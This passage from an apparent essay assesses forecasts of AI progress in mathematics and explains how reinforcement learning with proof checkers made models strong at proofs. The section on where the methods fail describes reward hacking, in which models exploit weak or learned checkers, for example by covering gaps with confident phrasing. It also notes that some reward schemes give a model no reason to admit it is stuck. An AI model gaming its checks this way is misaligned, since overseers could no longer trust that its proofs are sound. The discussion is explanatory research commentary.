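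The way AI Impacts words its questions may explain part of the error. Half the respondents name the year by which a task has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers imply later dates. In 2023, for AI that outperforms people at every task, respondents given the first version put a 50% chance 17 years away, and those given the second put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 24 years. If the wording had the same effect on the 2024 mathematics question, the first version alone would have given a forecast of about 21 years instead of 30, or 2045, which is still nearly two decades too late.

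In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began questioning a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. It asked them how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 60% for 2040.

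These numbers are hard to score because the panel's question relied on the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, including the two-year wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 because a solution would have to appear before the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, too late to count by the end of 2027, so Mayland's 2% will probably earn an almost perfect score even though AI solved a problem well before then.

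Todd, who is on the same panel, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 and now calls that estimate "woefully off". As a forecast of a correct proof, the 7% scores 0.86. But if it was his answer to the panel's question, it will probably score 0.005, because no prize can be awarded in time.

Mayland's 2030 forecast depended on how he weighed two kinds of evidence. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems, which by his rough estimate were about 100 years old on average. That history suggested slow progress. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and he gave it more weight than anything else. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, since AI solved Navier–Stokes about 20 months later, but the AI was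 OpenAI's. In December 2025, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, had given DeepMind and its academic partners a 22% chance in the market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*

Other public forecasts were closer, at least if a correct proof counts as a solution. In July 2025, Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put 55% on the years 2025 to 2029, which scores 0.20. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, 230 people had answered *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) by November 2025. They gave AI a 38% chance, which scores 0.38. A Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was much further off, with a median date of December 2059, although only 21 people had taken part. Terence Tao had guessed 2050.

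In late 2026, even after the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Riemann proof came out on 20 November, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.81. A 10% chance was high by historical standards for so short a period, since people had solved only one of the problems in 26 years.

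### Litt's bet on research papers

In March 2025, Daniel Litt staked $750 against Tamay Besiroglu's $250 that AI wouldn't autonomously write a paper of *Annals* quality by 2030, a standard that AI companies can't meet with one spectacular result. The bet breaks even at a 25% probability of success, so it shows that Litt thought the probability was lower and Besiroglu thought it was higher, but not by how much. Litt had called success by 2030 "quite unlikely".

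Litt conceded less than 18 months later, after OpenAI released its ten results in August 2026. He told Be Giant that he had been wrong about more than the speed of progress. In 2025 the models already had more mathematical knowledge than any person, and a human who knew that much would almost certainly have done very good research, so Litt had concluded that the models lacked some essential abilities. Some of these turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others weren't necessary because the models could make up for them with what they did better than people.

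Because Litt conceded early, the bet has no outcome to score, but it is still useful evidence that a sceptical expert changed his mind.

Some people had expected fast progress for years. In 2020 Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who worked on automated reasoning at Google, extrapolated that AI would match human mathematicians around 2030. AI solved famous open problems sooner than that, though most other forecasts were even later. It may still not match mathematicians at everything they do by 2030.

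### FrontierMath and the choice of curve

Besiroglu also helped create the benchmark that forecasters used most. In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of new problems written by expert mathematicians. The problems are very hard, but a program can check the answers. Tiers 1 to 3 make up the main set, and Tier 4 is a separate set of 48 harder problems.

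| Date | Best score, Tiers 1–3 | Best score, Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | |
| December 2024 | 24% | |
| October 2025 | | 13% |
| 21 December 2025 | 40.7% | 18.8% |
| September 2026 | 94% | 98% |

The scores for 21 December 2025 appear in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026*, and the 94% comes from Todd. The 13% is GPT-5 Pro's score in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the 98% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. That access doesn't seem to explain Astra's high score. A score of 98% means Astra missed only one of the 48 problems, so it must have solved at least 19 of the 20 that Epoch AI keeps from OpenAI.

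The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Their median forecast was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

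Todd's August 2025 forecasts for FrontierMath were much too low, though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He predicted scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI passed 32% a year early. A model had already reached 24% in December 2024, so his 2026 forecast allowed for a gain of only eight percentage points over two years.

Todd blames part of this mistake on expecting scores to rise in a straight line. A common alternative is to track the odds, p/(1 − p), which are the ratio of problems a model solves to problems it fails. A rise from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, and so does a rise from 80% to 90%. If the odds grow by the same factor every month, the score climbs slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Forecasters call this a straight line in log-odds, because the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each month.

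Applied to Tiers 1 to 3, the calculation runs as follows:

1. In November 2024 the score was 2%, so the odds were 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.020.
2. On 21 December 2025 the score was 40.7%, so the odds were 0.407/0.593 ≈ 0.686.
3. The odds grew about 34-fold in 13.4 months, or about 1.30-fold per month.
4. By mid-September 2026, another 8.8 months at that rate would multiply them by about 10, to 6.9.
5. Odds of 6.9 correspond to a score of 6.9/7.9 ≈ 87%.

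A straight line through the same two scores gives only 66%. The true score was 94%, so the log-odds estimate is far better.

This success is less impressive than it looks because the forecast depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI announced o3, the model that scored 24%, only weeks after the benchmark came out. The odds roughly doubled in the year after o3, so starting the calculation there lowers the forecast for September 2026 to 55%. A straight line from the same point gives 53%, so log-odds loses nearly all its advantage. Anyone who already knows the result can pick a curve and a starting date that lead to it, so an extrapolation counts as a forecast only if the forecaster chose both beforehand.

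Tier 4 is a fair test of the same method because the growth rate comes from other problems. Starting at 18.8% in December 2025 and multiplying the odds by 1.30 every month gives a score of about 70% for September 2026. AI scored 98%. The same extrapolation gives a score of 85% for the end of 2026, but in May 2026 traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* saw only a 16% chance of a score of 80% or more by then, and a 4% chance of 90% or more.

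### Forecasts that were too early

Some forecasters overestimated scores on the same benchmark. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a market with 14 traders, gave a 59% probability to a score of at least 50% and only 12% to the range that contained the actual score, 40.7%. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew forecasts from 293 people. No AI passed 85% by then, but one did within the next nine months.

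The 421 survey respondents who got FrontierMath right overestimated AI on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. They predicted 88% for the end of 2025, and the best model reached 80.9%. But they underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by almost half, according to Epoch AI.

Public figures made bolder predictions. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of them, and only the prediction of Olympiad gold by 2025 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks out the loudest predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd looked at a wider range and judges that leaders of AI companies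 were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

Low forecasts sometimes held up too. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users about the period before July 2025. The 73 forecasters settled on a 1% chance, and no AI solved one of the problems before that date.

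The table shows scores for the yes-or-no forecasts. For Millennium problems, a correct proof counts as a solution, even where the site's rules may require more.

| Event | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano, 2022 | Under 8% | Yes | At least 0.85 |
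| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky, 2022 | Over 16% | Yes | At most 0.71 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | Metaculus users | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem in 2025–2029 | Manifold traders, July 2025 | 55% | Yes | 0.20 |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | Metaculus users, November 2025 | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
| AI solves another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters, late 2026 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
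| FrontierMath score of 50% or more by the end of 2025 | Manifold traders, 2025 | 59% | No | 0.35 |
| Tier 4 score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 | Manifold traders, May 2026 | 4% | Yes | 0.92 |

The forecasters answered different questions at different times, so their scores don't show who forecast best. Someone forecasting in 2025 had seen three years of progress that the tournament's participants in 2022 had not.

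### Why most forecasts were too late

Forecasters also underestimated AI outside mathematics, but usually by less. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Most people on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. For the five formal forecasts Todd scored, three outcomes fell within the range he had given and two came much sooner than he expected.

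Some of the error came from uncertainty about the trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. This was sensible, but the faster rate continued and his forecasts came out too low.

Forecasters also expected open problems to be a different kind of challenge from hard exercises. Todd thought models might do well on FrontierMath, where somebody already knows each answer, and still fail to find new ideas. Benchmark scores would then have been weak evidence of research ability. The gap between the two turned out to be much smaller than he feared, at least for proofs and counterexamples.

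People who worked on AI and mathematics had trouble predicting which methods would matter. Yang-Hui He, who has applied machine learning to mathematics since 2017, described three approaches in a 2024 review: building formal proofs from axioms, finding patterns in mathematical data, and training language models on mathematical writing. In his view, the three were about equally promising, and language models were the least mature. By autumn 2026 he called that review "grossly outdated" (He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*).

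Forecasters couldn't have worked out when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved from benchmarks alone, even if they had read them accurately. They could extrapolate from FrontierMath scores, but a famous problem has no intermediate scores before it is solved. They had to guess how a benchmark score translates into the chance of solving such a problem, or rely on how long people had already failed to solve it. Mayland took the second approach seriously but recognized that a problem that is extremely hard for people may be easier for a machine.

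Forecasts on small sites can also become outdated. In August 2025, the median date among 18 forecasters on Metaculus was August 2035 for an AI working independently to solve a Millennium problem and have the solution published after peer review (Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024)). By June 2026, when AI had already disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the median had moved four months later, to December 2035. Only 17 forecasters were left on the question, which may mean that hardly anyone had updated their forecast.

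## Why did AI master proofs so quickly?

AI improved quickly at proofs mainly because a wrong attempt does little harm and a program can often detect it. A company can have a model try each problem many times and train it on the outcomes, without paying anyone to grade them. The models had also been trained on enough mathematics for some of those attempts to succeed. Companies then began letting trained models use far more computing power on each question. One explanation for the jump in ability during 2026 is that several such methods matured at once.

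### Training on attempts that pass

A language model starts by learning to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. As Kontorovich explains, a chatbot picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is partly random, the same model can write many different attempts at one problem.

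Reinforcement learning makes use of this variety. The model tries things, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a reward. For chatbots, the reward has often depended on which answers people prefer. In mathematics, companies can use a verifiable reward, one that a program can compute. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a problem.
2. The model writes several attempts at it, say eight.
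3. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that passing attempts become more likely and failing ones less likely.

The goal is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

Here θ is the model's parameters, D is the set of training problems, x is a problem and y is an attempt at it. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes y when given x. The reward is r(x, y), and E is the average over problems and attempts. If the reward is 1 for an attempt that passes and 0 otherwise, J(θ) is the share of attempts that pass.

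Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) can make this adjustment by comparing each attempt with the others at the same problem. An attempt i with reward rᵢ has advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s, where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If two of the eight attempts pass, m = 0.25 and s ≈ 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58.

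He describes GRPO as a way for a system to grade its own intermediate steps, but basic GRPO gives each attempt a single score. If a proof fails only on its last line, that score penalizes the good ideas in it along with the mistake.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

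This makes exploration, the search for attempts that work, important for hard problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 1,000, that chance is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and about 95% for 3,000. When p is one in a million, 1,000 attempts give a chance of only 0.1%. A program that typed random symbols would practically never produce a proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. A language model trained on textbooks and papers starts with a much higher success rate.

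The simplest checker compares a model's final answer with a known one. This works for contest questions and for FrontierMath. According to He, who helped write FrontierMath's Tier 4, each answer had to be an exact number of about 20 digits or more, which is too long to guess. But a model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, and a proof has no final number to compare, so training a model to write proofs requires some way of checking the argument itself.

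### Getting past human solutions

Hilton's essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* explains why he expected this kind of training to surpass human ability. Researchers built superhuman AI with relatively little effort for board games and video games, where a program can easily score the result. Mathematics is similar because a formal proof is either valid or invalid. Reacting to the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the methods to work more broadly, for "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

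Hilton argues that a superhuman system has to learn from solutions that people couldn't have produced, so a fixed collection of human solutions isn't enough. He thought that adding automatic problem generation and reliable translation from prose into formal statements would probably suffice, given enough computing.

The generated problems have to cover most of the mathematics people care about, and their difficulty has to rise in small steps. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and practice on easier versions raises this to once in 1,000. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts then rises from 0.1% to 63%, and the problem becomes usable for training. A program might generate easier versions by adding an assumption to a theorem or asking only for a special case. Some generated statements will be false, but they can be useful too if the model also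 earns a reward for disproving them.

Translating prose problems into formal language lets a strict checker judge them. Hilton doubted that prose alone could provide a reliable enough reward as problems got harder. He also doubted that a purely formal system could capture mathematicians' sense of which problems are interesting. He saw translation as essentially a coding task that people found hard mostly because it was laborious.

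Hilton was largely right about translation. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was about fourteen million lines long, according to He, who considers automatic formalization one of the main reasons for the speed of recent progress. It is harder to tell how much companies rely on generated problems. OpenAI didn't describe the training when it published its October results. Hilton also thought that progress might slow for a while when human data ran out, though he wasn't confident it would. The results of 2026 show no sign of a slowdown.

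### Checking proofs in Lean or in prose

A commenter replying to Hilton guessed instead that the 2025 Olympiad results came from models that had become good at checking informal proofs, without using formalization. Mathematicians have mostly improved the same way, by reading and criticizing arguments in prose. A model with this skill could also search through huge numbers of informal proofs when answering a question.

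Hilton agreed that formalization hadn't driven those results, but he guessed that training still depended on known answers or reference solutions, which don't exist for unsolved problems. He accepted that informal checking could work in principle, since it works for people. However, he worried that learned checkers are less robust than people, and he expected models to start using Lean as they had other tools.

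The best-known system of 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, used formal methods. It searched for a sequence of Lean statements leading to the theorem, and Lean checked each one. Together with a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 Olympiad, one point short of gold. By 2025, only about half of the systems that claimed gold used formal methods, according to Kontorovich. OpenAI's entry was a general-purpose model that wrote its proofs in prose, without tools or code. The Decoder reports that three former Olympiad winners graded the proofs.

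Prose had a practical advantage, because Lean's library lacked much of what researchers needed. In September 2025, Kontorovich couldn't use Lean to state most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them. In January 2026, the library still had no definition of the Bessel function, which physicists use constantly.

OpenAI's results in 2026 also suggest that its models work out proofs in prose. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its agents finished the proof before GPT-6 Astra formalized it. More than half of the October results came without a complete Lean proof, so finding them evidently didn't require one. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia also writes, checks and revises its solutions in natural language.

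An informal checker has to be very strict, because most attempts at a hard problem are wrong. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about ten wrong proofs for each correct one. If training rewards every accepted proof, it mostly reinforces mistakes. Cutting the false acceptance rate to 0.01% gives about ten correct proofs for each wrong one. If only one attempt in 10,000 were correct, the checker would have to be ten times as strict to keep that ratio.

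*MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system with a checker designed around this requirement. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M3 model to write proofs, check them and repair them in response to criticism. The checker is a language model, built in several layers so that it rarely accepts a wrong proof. By searching through many candidate proofs, M3 scored 35 of 42 on the 2025 International Olympiad and 36 of 42 on the 2026 US Olympiad, enough for gold on both. The US result is stronger evidence because solutions to the International Olympiad problems had been public for almost a year.

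Lean can also help train an informal checker. *LeanPRM* (2026) has a model write each proof twice, in prose and in Lean. Lean tests the formal steps, and a second model discards failures that come only from faulty Lean syntax. The remaining results show which steps of the prose proof are right, so nobody has to label them by hand. Training on these labels raised a small checker's accuracy in judging the steps of 200 new proofs from 48.2% to 74.7%, while training on PRM800K, an existing set of step labels, raised it only to 60.3%. Even 74.7% is far too low for research, but it shows that the two sides of the argument are compatible, because a model can learn from formal proofs and then check informal ones without Lean.

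The public evidence suggests that the commenter's account fits how the leading systems find most proofs, and that Lean mainly checks the proofs afterwards. This doesn't tell us how companies train the models, because a system that answers in prose may still have been trained on millions of Lean proofs.

The Riemann proof partly supports Hilton's view that formal checking becomes necessary beyond human ability. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge called his attempt at a readable version an "unreadable travesty of slop". People couldn't have checked a text like that in any reasonable time. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that the formal version contains more Lean code than people have ever written.

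### More computing for each question

Until recently, people often checked a model's work themselves as they used it. In October 2025, the mathematician Ernest Ryu asked ChatGPT about a popular method for finding the lowest point of a function, which Yurii Nesterov had proposed in 1983. Nobody had proved that the method always converges. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that ChatGPT kept giving Ryu incorrect proofs that contained some correct steps. Ryu put the correct steps into a new prompt and asked again. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

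Checking each step as it is written greatly reduces the work needed to reach a correct proof. In Kontorovich's example, a model attempts a 1,000-step argument and gets each step right 99% of the time. Without checking, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 23,000 tries, or once in about 23 million steps. With a perfect checker that catches each mistake at once, the model redoes only the bad steps and needs about 1,010 steps in total. The example is simplified, since in a real argument a correct step can still lead nowhere.

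In 2026, companies automated Ryu's role. Ryu describes teams in which some AI agents write proofs, others check them, and others review those checks. Agents can also call outside programs, for example to do arithmetic or run Lean. M3 generates a population of candidate proofs, criticizes and repairs them, and compares them in a tournament to choose the one it submits.

A single model can also get better results by working longer. OpenAI's Olympiad team increased its model's thinking time from seconds to hours, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. With more time, a model can try an approach, drop it if it fails and try another before answering.

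The published figures show how much the amount of computing varies:

| Work | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Average result in OpenAI's October release | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | Very roughly 1–20 million tokens |
| Navier–Stokes proof | 88 hours with 10,000 agents | About 130 billion tokens |
| All problems attempted in the same effort | | About 300 billion tokens |

Leech and colleagues estimated the tokens used for the October results, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) gives the number of agents. The other figures for Navier–Stokes come from OpenAI. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work in less than four days. Each would have written about 13 million tokens, which is within the range estimated for one entire October result.

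Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes part comes to $6.5 million at that price. However, OpenAI used an unreleased model, whose true cost is unknown. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and a few others, but it announced no second Millennium proof from the remaining 170 billion tokens, so this much computing was not enough for every problem.

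Other people's work may also have helped OpenAI move quickly. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. A rumour like that suggests that a large search is worth paying for. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the two proofs differ significantly. But it could not rule out that anonymized data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products had helped improve its models.

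### Where the methods fail

A perfect checker doesn't help if the formal statement is wrong. If a mistranslation turns a hard problem into an easy one, training rewards the model for solving the easy one. Mistranslated problems are likely to be overrepresented among the solved ones, because most correctly translated hard problems remain unsolved. Short statements built from standard definitions are safer. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement of OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses the library's existing zeta function, which leaves little room for error.

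A model can also earn rewards by exploiting a weakness in the checker, which researchers call reward hacking. Lean's compiler has been called "an incorruptible referee", but bugs found in Lean's kernel in 2026 show that this is slightly too strong. Learned checkers are much easier to exploit. If a checker tends to accept a confident "it is easy to see that", training will favour proofs that use this phrase to cover gaps in the argument. Using several checkers helps, but less if they are similar models that miss the same errors.

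If a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, a model gains nothing by saying that it is stuck. If a correct answer instead adds a point and a wrong one subtracts a point, an attempt with success probability p has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is better than the zero for not answering only when p is above one half. OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model did say that it couldn't solve the hardest problem, but in its published remarks the company doesn't say what kind of reward led to this.

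Problems without partial credit are a different obstacle. If a checker reports only that a proof failed, the model gets the same feedback for a near miss as for nonsense. Some questions avoid this because their answers come with a score. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a language model write short programs that construct mathematical objects, then keeps and modifies the programs whose objects score best. For example, a slightly better arrangement of points scores higher even if it isn't the best possible. Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It improved on the best known result for 23, usually by a little, and matched it for 36.

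Proving a theorem requires finding useful intermediate statements, and even experts may not know where to look. OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is an example. According to Leech and colleagues, the number theorist Frank Calegari considered it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

### How far the comparison with chess and Go holds

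Christian Szegedy based his forecast of superhuman theorem proving by 2030 on games. Computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so he expected theorem proving to follow after a similar interval. He recalls that he and his colleagues considered the argument a joke because it relied on only two data points. The forecast was too cautious for many kinds of problem, but that doesn't show that the comparison with games is sound.

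Games and formal proofs both have exact rules and outcomes that a program can judge, and a failed attempt at either does no harm. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without training on human games. A mathematical system that generated its own problems and checked its own proofs could improve in a similar way.

But proofs are harder to search than board games. A chess position typically allows a few dozen legal moves, while the next line of a proof can be almost anything, including a new definition. A program that tried possibilities without guidance would make little progress. Language models reduce this difficulty because they are trained on mathematicians' writing and so mostly propose plausible steps. In this respect they resemble AlphaGo, the earlier Go program, which learned from human games before it played against itself.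 They are less like AlphaZero, since no leading mathematical system has learned research mathematics without human writing.

A game also always ends with a result, so a program can learn something from every game. A search for a proof can run for weeks without revealing whether the statement is false or the proof is too hard to find. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some statements can't be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms, although mathematicians rarely run into them in practice.

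The lack of an opponent matters most for training. When a program plays against a copy of itself, its opponent is always equally strong, so it wins about half of the games that aren't drawn. Pass-or-fail rewards vary most at this rate. Their variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which is 0.25 when half of the attempts succeed and only about 0.01 when one in 100 does. Self-play therefore keeps the difficulty right automatically. But a mathematical problem doesn't get harder as the model improves, and once the model can always solve it, the model learns nothing more from it.

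Hilton's problem generator would have to take the opponent's place. To restore the balance, a company could reward one model for posing problems that another solves about half the time. But a problem can be hard without being worth solving. A model rewarded only for difficulty might produce ever longer calculations, and practicing on those might do little to help the other model solve problems mathematicians care about. Self-play in chess avoids this because beating a stronger opponent is the goal itself.

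## When is AI expected to surpass people in the rest of mathematics?

Forecasts run from "very shortly" to ten years, and few forecasters specify exactly which tasks they mean. Besides proving given statements, mathematicians choose questions, make definitions, build theories, judge which results matter and explain them. In *A beginning for mathematics* (September 2026), Litt wrote that AI "arguably" still did worse than people at theory-building, asking questions and exposition. He advised mathematicians against building their careers and institutions around this gap, because AI improves much faster than universities change.

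### What AI can do beyond proofs

AI already picks some of its own problems. Litt's August 2026 essay *The End of Mathematics* describes people who have OpenAI's Codex choose conjectures, settle them and check the work, producing several short papers a day. Hardly anyone reads these papers, sometimes not even their listed authors, so the number of papers is weak evidence of whether the questions were worth asking.

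Different models also tend to solve the same problems. Three groups found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture, which concerns sums of independent random quantities, at almost the same time. Two of the groups said that AI had found their proofs. Litt had pointed out in an early 2026 interview, Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that there were only three or four strong models and that their approaches varied much less than people's. So even if a model chose questions better than any one mathematician, thousands of mathematicians together could still explore more of the subject.

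AI can also rank problems by importance, but it can do this well for famous problems by repeating what mathematicians have written about them. Such rankings are therefore weak evidence that it can recognize when a new question matters, which is harder.

People have often supplied the concepts after AI has solved a problem. OpenAI's non-sofic group bridged a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who soon wrote a follow-up that simplified the result and built on it. Thom says in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* that the concepts emerged as people engaged with the proof.

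*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) gives a smaller example from Williamson's own research. He and his colleagues wanted to find the largest hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) inside a network of all the ways to order n objects, where two orderings are connected if swapping two objects turns one into the other. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve wrote a program overnight that beat everything they had found. They spent several days working out what the program was doing, and found a natural construction whose dimension grows like n log n, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

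People took the last step in both cases, so neither case shows that AI would have failed at it. The Riemann proof suggests that AI can go further, because finding a substitute for multiplicity is close to inventing a concept.

AI models are more clearly weak at explaining mathematics. Melanie Matchett Wood, who helped write a human version of the unit distance result, told The Washington Post that the best models explain the easy parts at length and rush through the hard ones. But companies could train this ability fairly directly by having students read a model's explanation of a theorem, testing them on it, and rewarding the model according to their scores. Testing students is slow and expensive compared with checking proofs in Lean, though a weaker AI model could stand in for some of the students.

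### Can a model learn taste?

Mathematicians use "taste" to mean the ability to tell promising questions and definitions from pointless ones. A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have it. In logic, for example, one can define "a or b" as "not (not-a and not-b)". Lean accepts this definition, but it would also accept a useless combination of the same symbols, and its rules don't explain why people gave the first one a name.

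Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, asks what loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, would lead to the discovery of calculus. He grants that optimization can produce unexpected abilities within a given space of possibilities, but sees no sign that it can produce a new conceptual framework. He compares two treatments of equations of degree five. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve them. Évariste Galois later studied the symmetries of the solutions to explain which equations such formulas can solve. A reward for valid proofs would score the two equally because both settle the original question, even though Galois's theory transformed algebra and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof.

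One reply is that a model can learn taste from human writing. Williamson gives the example of a geometry textbook with a symbol missing from a proof. A reader who follows the argument can almost certainly fill in the symbol, so a model that predicts such symbols well must have some kind of understanding. Similarly, predicting which definition a good author will introduce next requires some sense of what is worth defining.

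Klainerman objects that books and papers record finished ideas and leave out the thinking that produced them. Papers also rarely describe failed attempts at proofs, yet reinforcement learning helped models learn to search for proofs. His objection is therefore strongest if there is no usable reward for concepts. People rarely grade concepts explicitly in writing, partly because, as Bessis complains, the profession awards "zero points" for definitions. Imitating existing mathematicians would also tend to reproduce their taste, which isn't enough to surpass them.

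A definition's later usefulness could provide the missing reward. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, proposes a way to measure it. Let p_M(T | B) be the probability that a system M proves a theorem T within a computing budget B. The theorem must be one that people know but that the system has never seen. The system's "Machine horizon" is the set of theorems it can prove with at least a chosen probability p:

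H_M(B; p) = {T : p_M(T | B) ≥ p}

Runge would add each new piece of mathematics to the system and measure how much the horizon grows, or how much less computing the system needs to prove the same theorems. Suppose a system can reliably prove 60 of 200 hidden theorems, and 75 once it is given a new definition and some basic facts about it. The definition then scores 15. A pointless definition would score about zero. Galois's theory would presumably score far more than Abel's proof.

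Judging one definition with this reward would take 6,000 hours of model time, at ten three-hour attempts on each of 200 theorems. The reward would also miss theories that open up new subjects, because the hidden theorems come from existing subjects. Bernhard Riemann, for example, described his geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and its most famous use, in general relativity, came in 1915. A definition that helps a machine also may not help a person. Runge himself suggests, only as a hypothesis, that machines will remain unable to find some unexpected definitions and viewpoints.

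AI might also develop taste as a by-product of solving hard problems, if the hardest ones can't be solved without new concepts. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier judges current AI weak at building sustained new theory but warns that this may not last. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman points out that people wrongly said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but never research. The trend is real, but it may not extend to theory-building, because contest and research problems both have solutions that someone can check.

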